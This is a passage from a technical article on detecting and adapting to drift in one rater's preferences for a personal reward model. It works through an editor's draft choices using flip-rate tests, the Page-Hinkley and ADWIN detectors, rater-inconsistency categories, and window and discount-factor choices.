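The first editor's excess is 0.6², or 36 percentage points. Because the formula squares the change, small drifts barely raise the flip rate. A shift from 80% to 70% adds only one percentage point, too little to detect with any realistic number of repeats.

The floor needs repeats from both before and after the suspected change, because a rater who becomes more decisive flips less often. If an editor goes from choosing one option 80% of the time to choosing it 90% of the time, the flip rate across the change is 26%, which is lower than the old floor of 32%. A test that used only the old floor would miss the change.

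Memory can make noise look like drift. Suppose an editor who didn't remember their earlier answers would flip 25% of them when asked again, whatever the interval. In 60% of within-session repeats, however, the editor remembers the earlier answer and gives it again. Only the other 40% can flip, so the measured noise floor is 10%. A month later the editor has forgotten the answers, and the flip rate is 25%. The increase looks like substantial drift, although the editor's preferences haven't changed.

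Swapping the two drafts on the screen makes a repeated pair harder to recognise. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* saw repeated pairs in reversed order after a substantial delay, and their ratings were still highly stable. A safer design compares repeats after two long intervals, such as two weeks and ten weeks. The editor has probably forgotten most of the answers by two weeks, so memory can't explain much of the difference between the two sets of repeats.

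Two long intervals also help distinguish lasting drift from moods that last for a whole session. Suppose an editor's p is 90% in half of all sessions and 70% in the rest, at random. The flip rate averages 30% within a session and 32% between sessions, however long the interval between them. With lasting drift, the flip rate rises as the interval grows, because a longer interval is more likely to contain the change. If every repeat comes one week after the original, only the repeats in session 11 compare an answer from before the first editor's change with one from after it.

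The number of repeats needed depends on the two flip rates. The calculations below use a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An arm is all the repeats at one interval. The third column is the square root of the excess, which gives the typical size of the change in p.

| Flip rate, short interval | Flip rate, long interval | Typical change in p | Repeats needed in each arm |
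|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 22 points | 686 |
| 10% | 25% | 39 points | 100 |
| 30% | 45% | 39 points | 163 |
| 32% | 68% | 60 points | 30 |

An editor could tell 10% from 25% in ten weekly sessions by answering ten repeats for each arm in every session. This would use half of the 40 weekly comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of a person's items, which suits projects where each annotator rates thousands. At that rate, this editor would answer two or three repeats a week and need more than a year to collect 200.

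Suppose the counts are 10 flips in 100 at the short interval and 25 in 100 at the long one. The program can compare them with a test of equal proportions. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, describe a drift detector called STEPD that uses this test to compare a model's accuracy on recent and older data. For flip rates, the calculation is

z = (0.25 − 0.10 − 0.01) / √(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.6.

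Here 0.175 is the combined flip rate of the two arms, and 0.01 corrects for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates are equal, is about 0.009. With very few flips, Fisher's exact test is safer because it doesn't use this approximation.

The program should run the test once, on a date chosen in advance. A program that checks at the 5% level after each of ten sessions, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. If it needs to check every week, it can use a level of 0.5% each time, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm over ten checks below 5%.

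### Which way the answers flip

The direction of the flips often reveals drift sooner than their number. With a fixed p, the editor flips from longer to shorter with probability p(1 − p) and from shorter to longer with the same probability. About half the flips should therefore go each way, whatever the value of p. If p changes to q, the difference between the two probabilities is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

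This formula doesn't square the change, so a 10-point drift shows up as a 10-point difference.

Suppose 20 of the 25 long-interval flips go from the longer draft to the shorter one. Without drift, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin. An exact binomial test then gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 in either direction.

The 20 flips toward the shorter draft and 5 toward the longer may combine noise with a real change in preference. Noise might have caused five flips in each direction, and the editor might have reversed preference on the other 15 pairs. Other mixtures fit the same counts, but looking through the 20 pairs that flipped toward the shorter draft could show whether they have something in common, such as all being for the phone edition.

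A complete reversal like the first editor's is much easier to detect. If the program repeats 25 pairs from before session 11 in later sessions, about 16 answers should flip toward the shorter draft and one toward the longer, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. The program can get this result in a single session, without measuring the noise floor first.

The test works only if the program picks pairs for repetition without regard to the original answer. If it repeats only pairs where the editor chose the longer draft, every flip must go toward the shorter one. The test can also miss real drift when changes cancel out. An editor might come to prefer shorter drafts about politics and longer ones about sport, and the flips would then balance if the program sorted them only by length. The overall flip rate would still rise, which is a reason to run both tests.

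The program must record each flip by a feature of the drafts, such as length, and not by screen position. Suppose the longer draft is on the left the first time and on the right the second. An editor who picks the left draft both times has flipped from longer to shorter. An editor who picks left and then right has kept choosing the longer draft. A program that compares only positions would miss the first editor's flip and record a false one for the second.

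A habit of clicking on one side can look like drift. If the program always shows the longer draft on the left first and swaps the drafts for the repeat, an editor who always clicks left will seem to switch from the longer draft to the shorter one every time. The flip rate would be 100%, although a fixed p can't produce a long-run rate above 50% when position has no effect. The program can prevent the false direction by putting the longer draft on the left in a random half of the first showings, so that the habit causes equal numbers of flips in both directions.

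It is also best to choose the feature before looking at the answers, because drafts differ in many features, such as length, reading level and number of quotations. A program that tests ten independent features at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one false trend. Requiring a p-value below 0.005 for each of the ten keeps that chance under 5%, and the split of 20 to 5 still meets that threshold.

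### Separating fatigue from drift

Fatigue can change both the number of flips and their direction. Take the editor who picks the longer draft 80% of the time when alert and 60% of the time when tired at the end of a session. If this editor judges a pair early in one session and again late in another, the judgement will flip 44% of the time, compared with 32% for two early showings. That 44% consists of 32% toward the shorter draft and 12% toward the longer one. If the original judgements all came early and the repeats all came late, both tests would indicate drift even though the editor was only tired.

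Placing repeats at both ends of a session helps distinguish drift from fatigue. The program takes pairs that the editor first judged early in one session and puts half of their repeats in the first ten comparisons of a later session and half in the last ten. Fatigue raises the flip rate only in the late group, while a lasting change raises it in both. Drift therefore remains a good explanation if the early repeats also flip more often than they used to.

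Fatigue is harder to control for when a pair is repeated within a session, because the second showing always comes later than the first. With 20 other pairs in between, a 40-comparison session has no room to keep both showings early. Fatigue can therefore raise the measured noise floor, which hides drift, while memory of the first answer lowers it. These errors may not cancel out. Comparing repeats after two weeks with repeats after ten weeks avoids both problems if the program places all the showings early in their sessions.

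Fatigue may be slight in sessions of this length. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preference ratings for text and audio, found no loss of data quality in longer sessions and considers sessions of up to an hour workable, but it does not establish when quality starts to fall. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes having people judge the same items again as the standard way to measure self-consistency, but warns that this takes time and money and can lead tired annotators to become careless and lower their standards. Repeats should therefore replace some of the 40 comparisons instead of making the session longer.

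### Watching for a rise in prediction errors

Tracking the model's errors on ordinary comparisons takes less effort. Before each comparison, the model predicts which draft the editor will choose, and the program records 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. A lasting rise in the average suggests that the model is out of date. For the first editor, a model that always predicts the longer draft is wrong 20% of the time through session 10 and 80% of the time from session 11 on.

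Bayram and colleagues note that these methods need quick feedback on predictions. The editor provides it immediately during a session, but the program gets none when it chooses drafts by itself during the week. The feedback is also noisy. According to *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023), every type of detector has trouble distinguishing noise from real drift and has to balance quick adaptation against resistance to noise.

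The Page-Hinkley test, which dates from 1954, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. After each comparison, the program takes four steps:

1. It updates the mean of all the recorded errors so far.
2. From the newest value (0 or 1), it subtracts this mean and a small constant called the slack, and adds the result to a running total.
3. It subtracts the lowest value the total has ever had from its present value.
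4. If the difference is larger than a chosen threshold, it signals a change.

While the error rate is steady, positive and negative deviations roughly cancel, and the slack slowly lowers the total. When the rate jumps from 20% to 80%, each comparison at first adds about 0.6 to the total on average. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, implements the test as *PageHinkley*, with a default threshold of 50 and a slack of 0.005. With these settings, the test would detect the first editor's change after about 94 comparisons, in the third session after it happened. A threshold of 10 and a slack of 0.02 would shorten the delay to about 18 comparisons.

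ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses how far back to look. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users wouldn't have to guess how quickly their data change, and proved limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The program adds the newest error value to a window of earlier ones.
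2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point, and calculates the mean of each part.
3. If the two means differ by more than a threshold at any split, it signals a change and removes the older values.
4. It checks the shortened window in the same way until no split exceeds the threshold.

Bayram and colleagues give the threshold as 2ε, where

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)).

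Here n is the number of values in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the two parts, and a smaller δ allows fewer false alarms. When one part is small, m is small and the threshold is high, so a few values that are unusual by chance don't cause an alarm. As new values accumulate, the threshold falls and ADWIN can detect smaller changes.

The table compares the delays in a calculated example where the model makes 400 predictions with a 20% error rate before the change. The errors match the stated rates exactly.

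| Detector and settings | Comparisons until detection, errors rise to 80% | Comparisons until detection, errors rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley, threshold 50, slack 0.005 | 94 | 375 |
| Page-Hinkley, threshold 10, slack 0.02 | 18 | 60 |
| ADWIN, simple version, δ = 0.05 | 32 | 1,080 |

At 40 comparisons a week, 1,080 comparisons take 27 weeks. Missing this smaller change for that long would do less harm than it might seem, because an editor who now picks the longer draft 60% of the time still prefers longer drafts. The program's recommendations remain right, even if its predicted probabilities are too high. Later versions of ADWIN should detect the change faster than the simple rule, because they use a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors.

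Detecting changes quickly leads to more false alarms. Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh (2014), in *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams*, ran several detectors on simulated streams of 200,000 zeros and ones whose average never changed. They gave Page-Hinkley a threshold of 10 and a slack of 0.02 so that its delay was similar to ADWIN's. Page-Hinkley produced an average of 190 false alarms at an error rate of 30% and 252 at 50%, compared with 5.5 and 6.3 for ADWIN. Part of the gap arose because Page-Hinkley checked for a change after every value. The gap narrowed when the detectors checked only at intervals, but Page-Hinkley still had a much higher false-alarm rate at both error rates.

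For one editor, 190 false alarms in 200,000 comparisons would mean about one every six months. That is tolerable if an alarm only leads to more questions, but not if it makes the program delete 400 good judgements. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of the errors. Errors may have increased because the editor was tired, or because the drafting program began to produce a kind of summary the model had never seen. Repeated items rule out the second explanation, since the article and both drafts are the same as before.

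The Page-Hinkley test and repeated comparisons work well together. Bayram and colleagues describe hierarchical detectors, in which one layer gives a warning and another confirms or rejects it. A personal system could use a sensitive Page-Hinkley test for the warning, then spend part of the next session repeating 25 comparisons from before the suspected change. If most of the flips go in one direction, the program can start to discount the old judgements. If the flips are balanced and no more common than usual, the program keeps its archive, having used 25 comparisons on the check.

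### Inconsistent raters and raters who have changed

These tests treat p as a fact about the rater, but some answers may not reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They divide annotators' responses into four kinds:

- *Non-attitudes.* The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
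- *Constructed preferences.* The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. An annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- *Measurement artifacts.* The task or the person's attention has failed. An annotator gave 47 points, and on another occasion 1, to a reply that only repeated the user's question.
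- *Genuine preferences.* The person has a real attitude, although it may still be weak or unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, repairing the task when there are artifacts, and improving how the question is asked when preferences are constructed. They accept that variable answers can still be useful. Someone who chooses one option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn, and the Bradley-Terry model also treats these choices as a weak preference.

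Their diagnostics check four types of consistency. Temporal consistency, the opposite of the flip rate, is agreement between answers to the same item at different times. Framing consistency is agreement between answers to questions that differ only in wording. For the editor, a framing test might use "Which draft is better?" in one session and "Which draft would you publish?" in another. Order consistency is agreement across different orders of presentation, and cross-item consistency is a coherent position across several items that concern the same value. None of the four reveals when a person consistently understands a criterion in an unintended way, such as taking "better" to mean "easier to edit".

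The researchers applied the temporal test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange. For example, they counted the scores for "Hello" as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain them. The sample contains only large differences, so the shares don't apply to ratings in general.

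Wording strongly affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persisted even among annotators who passed attention checks.

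The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging therefore doesn't cancel out the inconsistent answers, because the less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings.

For each person and theme, the filter behind this result divides the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings, so it doesn't need repeated items. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how scattered the ratings are. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on one theme can also get a high ratio, so the filter may remove some thoughtful annotators. In simulated panels of five, the majority label changed on 17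 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators took part, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some labels were evidently close enough to flip with any change of panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to a better reward model.

For a personal system, the main difficulty is that a rater whose preferences have changed also looks inconsistent. The first editor flips on 68% of the pairs repeated across session 11, more often than someone answering at random would. None of the four categories describes someone who held one firm preference and now holds another. Filtering out inconsistent raters would exclude the only person the system serves. Filtering out inconsistent items would remove the pairs that differ in length, where the editor's taste has changed, and keep those where one draft contains an error. The remaining data would look clean but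 contain little information about the editor's preferences on length.

The order of the answers can distinguish drift from noise. Suppose the editor judges two pairs, each twice before session 11 and twice after it. The answers are longer, longer, shorter, shorter on the first pair and longer, shorter, longer, shorter on the second. The measure of response stability that Keswani and colleagues used ignores order, so both pairs score 0.5, the lowest possible value. But the editor's answers on the first pair were consistent within each period, while those on the second varied within both.

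If an editor compares the same two drafts four times and picks one draft twice, then the other twice, the switch could easily be luck. An editor who answers at random would produce this pattern in one pair out of eight, or about five pairs out of 40. If 15 of the 40 pairs show it and nearly all of them switch to the shorter draft, noise is a poor explanation. A program that filters out inconsistent pairs should therefore measure consistency separately before and after a suspected change, and remove only the pairs on which the editor was inconsistent within a period.

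## Choosing how much of the past to count

When repeated comparisons show that an editor's preference has changed, the program still has to choose how many old judgements to count. An estimate from a few recent judgements is unstable, because the editor sometimes picks the draft they like less, while one from a long archive is stable but may be out of date. Any window or discount factor trades one of these errors for the other, and in a simple case a few lines of algebra give the best balance.

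### Too few judgements or too many old ones

Suppose the editor's probability of picking the longer draft is near 50% and moves in one direction by δ with each judgement. The program estimates this probability as the share of "longer" answers among the last r judgements.

Part of the error is chance. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, and near 50% its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average of r independent answers has a variance of 0.25/r. The rest comes from age. The judgements in the window are about r/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current preference by about δr/2. This lag is a bias, which means that it pushes the estimate the same way every time. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

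mean squared error = 0.25/r + (δr/2)².

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −0.25/r² + δ²r/2, equals zero, and that gives

r³ = 0.5/δ².

If δ is 0.002, the preference moves 8 percentage points in a week of 40 comparisons. Then r³ is 125,000, so the best window is 50 comparisons, slightly more than one session. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated probability. The last column repeats the calculation for a drift of one point a week.

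| Window r | Chance error | Lag at 8 points a week | Total error at 8 points a week | Total error at 1 point a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.010 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.052 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.043 |

The program doesn't need to find the exact best window length. At the faster drift, halving the ideal window raises the error by 19%, and doubling it raises the error by 29%. A window of 200, four times the ideal, more than doubles the error.

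When drift slows from eight points a week to one, the best window grows only fourfold, to 200, and the error falls only by half. Even slow drift therefore limits how much a program can learn from a long archive.

A designer who doesn't know how fast preferences are changing can average the estimates from several windows. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, found that this beats a single window for all but the smallest changes, in theory and on weekly returns from 20 equity index futures. In the editor's case, averaging windows of 25, 50, 100 and 200 gives an error of 0.108 at the faster drift and 0.055 at the slower one. Neither error is the lowest in its column, but averaging avoids the error of 0.203 that a window of 200 could give.

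### Turning a window into a discount factor

A discount factor γ gives the newest judgement a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the next γ², and so on. We can compare this with a window by calculating its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted judgements that would give the same precision. If the weights are w, the weighted share of "longer" answers has a variance of 0.25 × Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted share of n answers has a variance of 0.25/n, so the two are equal when n = (Σw)²/Σw².

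Over a long archive, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) and their squares to 1/(1 − γ²), so

effective sample size = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

Discounting by a factor γ gives an effective sample size of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which equals 50 when γ is 49/51, or about 0.961. The evidence then has the same mean age as in a window of 50. Ages in the window run from 0 to 49 and average 24.5, and the weighted mean age under discounting, γ/(1 − γ), is also 24.5. Under steady drift the lag depends only on the mean age, so both methods have the same expected error.

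However, they spread the weight differently. At γ = 49/51, a judgement loses half its weight after about 17 more judgements (its half-life), and about 14% of the total weight still falls on judgements that a window of 50 would ignore.

In pandas, a data-analysis library for Python, the same γ can be set with a "span" of 50, a "center of mass" of 24.5 or a half-life of 17.3. Definitions of effective size also differ. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), which analyses preference training with exponentially decaying weights, uses the sum of the weights, which is 25.5 here, about half the figure above. A designer who copies an "effective window" from one paper into another's formula can therefore end up with twice the intended memory.

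### Abrupt changes and slow drift

The two methods differ more after an abrupt change. The next table shows the average estimate each method would give for the first editor, who picked the longer draft 80% of the time until session 11 and 20% afterwards.

| Judgements since the change | Window of 50 | Discount factor 49/51 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 60% |
| 20 | 56% | 47% |
| 40 | 32% | 32% |
| 50 | 20% | 28% |
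| 80 | 20% | 22% |

The model starts to recommend shorter drafts after 18 judgements with discounting and after 26 with the window. Both methods make the switch within a week, whereas the model that weighted all judgements equally took ten weeks. The window then removes the old preference completely, while discounting keeps a trace of it for several more weeks.

A window does better still if someone can date the change. If the editor remembers switching to phone readers in session 11, the program can start the window there and has no stale judgements in it at all. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the ideal weights for a single abrupt change of known date and size. Every judgement after the change gets the same weight, and every judgement before it gets the same lower weight. With n old judgements and a change of λ, measured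 in standard deviations of the noise, the old weight as a fraction of the new one is

1/(1 + nλ²).

For the first editor, n is 400 and λ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so an old judgement should count 1/901 as much as a new one, and discarding the old ones loses almost nothing.

If the editor's preference had dropped only from 55% to 50%, λ would be 0.1 and each old judgement should keep a fifth of its weight. After one session of 40 new comparisons, the ideal weights give a typical error of 0.046. Counting all 440 judgements equally gives 0.051, and counting only the 40 new ones gives 0.079. So a program that correctly detected this change and deleted the earlier judgements would make less accurate estimates than one that kept them.

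Pesaran and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy smooth discounting loses when the change is abrupt. In one case, a shift of one standard deviation came five observations before the end of a series of 100. A window that began at the shift cut the mean squared forecast error to 63% of its value under equal weights, while a discount factor of 0.95 cut it only to 92%.

That calculation assumes the window is set using the correct date of the change, which is hard to find in practice. When the same researchers forecast economic growth in nine countries, methods that relied on estimated dates performed poorly. Their analysis also suggests that an error in the date generally does more harm than an error in the size of the change. A window is therefore a good choice when the rater can supply the date, or when the change is large enough to estimate its date from the rater's answers.

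Discounting suits a preference that keeps moving a little. For a random walk, in which each judgement brings a small random step up or down, Pesaran and colleagues show that exponentially declining weights are close to ideal if the archive is long. The right γ satisfies

step size / noise = (1 − γ)/√γ.

With γ at 49/51, the ratio is 0.04. The noise in one answer is 0.5 near 50%, so this γ suits random steps of about 0.02. That is ten times the steady step in the earlier example, because random steps partly cancel out instead of adding up as steady ones do.

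Discounting also changes the estimate more smoothly than a window does. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) lists drawbacks of windows including sudden jumps in predictions, the difficulty of choosing a window size, and the memory needed to store the contents. Memory isn't a problem with one editor's few thousand records, but jumps might be, since a weekly session of 40 records replaces four fifths of a 50-record window at once.

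### How the trade-off depends on the model

A real system learns a whole rule for predicting choices, and a more flexible rule needs more evidence. Learning theory covers this case with a bound on the extra error that a rule fitted to the last r judgements makes, compared with the best available rule:

error of order √(ν/r) + rΔ.

"Of order" means that the formula leaves out constant multipliers. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, ν, measures how flexible the family of rules is. It is the largest number of questions for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. The drift limit, Δ, is the most that the probability of any combination of questions and answers can change from one judgement to the next.

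The two terms balance when r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is then of order (νΔ)^(1/3). The window depends on the drift in the same way as in the editor's example, where r was (0.5/δ²)^(1/3). A family of rules that is eight times as flexible needs a window twice as long and still has twice the error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) cites a matching lower bound for estimating the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes, so no method avoids the trade-off in the worst case.

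Short windows should therefore go with simple models. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, using simulated streams of 5,000 examples to compare three related classifiers of increasing flexibility with windows of 20, 50 and 500. Under fast drift, the simplest classifier had the lowest error, and it did best with the window of 20. Under medium drift, the intermediate classifier with the window of 50 had the lowest error, and under slow drift, the most flexible classifier had the lowest error.

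Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the two more flexible classifiers did better with longer windows under fast drift. They had too many probabilities to estimate for any window to keep up with the ones that were changing. The best they could do was estimate the few that stayed fixed, and more data always helped with those. If a personal reward model improves whenever its window gets longer, the rater's preferences may be stable, or the model may be too flexible to follow the drift.

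### Finding a window without knowing the drift

All these formulas require the speed of the drift, which nobody knows in advance. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) observes that the vast majority of drift detectors leave the user to set the window size.

One way to set the discount factor is to replay the archive. The program tries several factors, predicting each past answer from the answers before it, and keeps the factor with the smallest error. *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting* (2022) similarly fits decay rates to data, either by searching a grid of values or by following the gradient of the error. But one editor provides little data for this. By a rough calculation, telling a window of 50 from one of 100 at the faster drift takes about 800 judgements, or 20 weeks. A preference that moves eight points a week would go from 0% to 100% in 13 weeks,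 before there was enough data to choose between the windows.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, avoid estimating the drift at all. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with r = 1, the latest judgement alone.
2. Compare the estimate from the last r judgements with the estimate from the last 2r.
3. If the gap is no larger than chance could produce, double r and compare again.
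4. If the gap is larger, stop and use the last r judgements. Also stop when the archive has fewer than 2r.

Comparing the averages over the last r and 2r judgements is enough because doubling the window always reduces the chance error by a known amount, and the drift error it adds can't exceed the gap between the two true averages. Doubling is worthwhile while that gap is small. A large gap means that the preference changed within the last 2r judgements, and every longer window would include that change too.

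The next table shows the algorithm run for the first editor after session 12, 80 judgements after the change. The individual answers are invented to match the editor's rates. The gap between the two shares is half the difference between the share in the newer r answers and the share in the older r, so without drift its standard error is at most 0.5/√(2r). The allowed gap is twice that, or 0.71/√r.

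| r | "Longer" in the last r | "Longer" in the last 2r | Gap (points) | Allowed gap (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 71 | Double |
| 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 25 | 50 | Double |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 0 | 35 | Double |
| 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 16 | 6 | 25 | Double |
| 16 | 3 of 16 | 6 of 32 | 0 | 18 | Double |
| 32 | 6 of 32 | 13 of 64 | 2 | 13 | Double |
| 64 | 13 of 64 | 54 of 128 | 22 | 9 | Stop, use 64 |

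The last 128 judgements include 48 from before the change, which is why the gap suddenly widens. The program keeps a window of 64, all from after the change, and estimates the probability at 20%. It does this without being given the time or size of the change. ADWIN, the detector described earlier, works in the other direction, cutting old values off a long window, and reaches a similar result.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with a probability the user chooses, their algorithm's error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. If preferences haven't drifted, the algorithm uses at least half of the archive. It also still works when an editor wavers between two similar preferences, because its guarantee depends on how far past preferences are from the current one. A method that added up every small change would measure a lot of drift and choose too short a window.

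The proof requires a much larger allowance than the run above used. For yes-or-no answers and a 5% chance of failure, the proven threshold can't stop the doubling before r reaches 2,048. The comparison at that point needs 4,096 judgements, about two years of the editor's sessions. A threshold of two standard errors is more practical but lacks the guarantee, and it can stop the doubling too early or too late. With 480 judgements, no drift and a true probability of 50%, it stops too early in about 23% of runs. Starting at r = 32 lowers this to about 11%.

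Under steady drift, the doubling rule tends to stop too late. At eight points a week, the expected gap first exceeds the allowance at r = 128, where the typical error is 0.135, compared with 0.087 for a window of 50. With an allowance of one standard error, the rule would usually stop by 64, but with no drift it would also stop by chance at roughly one doubling in three.

For a rule with several features, the program has to find the largest gap in error rate between the older and newer halves of the 2r judgements, over all the rules it could have learned. Mazzetto and Upfal turn this into an ordinary fitting problem. The program reverses the answers in the newer half only, then looks for the rule that best fits both halves. If preferences haven't changed, no rule can fit one half and the reverse of the other. If the editor has switched from preferring longer drafts to preferring shorter ones,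 "pick the longer one" fits both halves well, which indicates a change. An exact answer is hard to compute for many families of rules, but an approximation still gives a weaker guarantee. Like the detectors that track prediction errors, the test can react to a change in the articles themselves.

Mazzetto later replaced the worst-case allowance with one calculated from the data. This should help most when a rater picks from a changing catalogue, because the earlier method requires a fixed, known number of possible outcomes.

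### Where a single window or discount factor fails

So far, a judgement's age has meant the number of judgements made after it. Age can also be measured in calendar time, and pandas accepts a half-life in either unit. A half-life of 17 judgements is about three days at 40 comparisons a week. The choice matters if the editor takes a six-week holiday. Counting judgements leaves the weights unchanged over the holiday, while using calendar time reduces each one to 1/16,384 of its earlier value. The estimate stays the same during the holiday because all the weights shrink by the same factor, but the editor's first new answer then outweighs the entire archive and moves the estimate to nearly 0% or 100%. Setting a minimum weight for old judgements prevents this jump.

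It is better to measure a judgement's age by counting later judgements if the editor's taste develops through judging, and by calendar time if it follows events such as a shift to phone readers. The number of comparisons per week affects the best window either way. If the preference moves eight points a week and the editor does 80 comparisons a week instead of 40, δ halves to 0.001. The best window then grows from 50 judgements to 79 but covers seven days instead of nine.

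Any fixed rate of forgetting works badly when preferences recur. If an editor wants short bulletins only during elections, other judgements will have filled the window by the next campaign, and the program will have to learn the preference again from nothing. In the 1990s, Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* described learners that store old descriptions of a concept. When a learner detects a possible change, it checks whether a stored description fits the latest examples better than the current one. A few examples can be enough to tell. If the editor would choose the shorter draft 80% of the time under the stored preference and 20% under the current one, each shorter choice multiplies the odds in favour of the stored preference by four, and each longer choice divides them by four. Four shorter choices out of five therefore multiply the odds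 by 64.

Different aspects of a preference can also drift at different speeds. Suppose a quarter of the comparisons test whether the editor rejects factual errors, which happens 95% of the time and never changes. A window of 50, chosen because the preference for length changes quickly, contains only 12 or 13 of these comparisons, so the estimate of the 95% rate has a typical error of 6 points. Using the full archive of 480 would reduce that error to 2 points. Separate tallies with separate windows solve this for a few known features. The choice of neighbours in a case base and the training penalties in a reward model need their own versions of this solution.

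Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy propose selective forgetting. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, their program increases its uncertainty about the features involved and leaves the rest unchanged. They calculate that if drift affects about 5 of a model's 128 internal dimensions, uniform forgetting creates roughly 25 times as much uncertainty as selective forgetting for the same recovery. In their experiment, which reversed the ratings of half the users, selective forgetting scored 0.641. The best of three sliding windows scored 0.560, barely above the 0.542 for random choice. However, the experiment is a weak test of whether selective forgetting helps with a single person. It reversed the affected users' ratings completely, so the stable information that the windows lost came mainly from other users.

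In the largest test on real raters, predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used more than 100 million film ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave between 1999 and 2005. He tried a range of exponential decay rates in two kinds of recommender, one of which works from similar items. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker, even though customers' tastes changed over those years. Koren's explanation is that many old preferences persist, each customer supplies little data, and old ratings reveal patterns shared across customers and films. He got better results by modelling how each customer's ratings changed over time, which let the system use the whole history.

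A system with one rater can't benefit from patterns across customers, so old judgements are less useful to it than they were to Netflix. But it is just as short of data, and some of its rater's preferences will last just as long. Any search for the best discount factor should therefore include γ = 1, which counts every judgement equally.

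## Deciding which questions to ask again

Windows and discount factors change how much the editor's existing judgements count, but they can't help if the program stops collecting judgements about an option. So far, every pair has contained one longer and one shorter draft. Suppose that after session 8 the program shows only drafts its model scores highly, all of them long. When the editor's preference reverses at session 11, the archive doesn't show it, because every choice is between two long drafts. Discounting leaves the estimate for short drafts unchanged, as it did during the editor's six-week holiday.

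To detect the change, the program has to show a short draft now and then, even though its model predicts a rejection. If the model is right, that offer is wasted. Researchers who work on bandit problems study how often such trials are worth making.

### Bandits and dynamic regret

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces K options, picks one in each of T rounds, and sees only that option's reward. In the editor's case, suppose for now that the program offers one draft at a time and the reward is 1 if the editor accepts it and 0 otherwise. Regret is the expected reward the program loses by not making the best choices.

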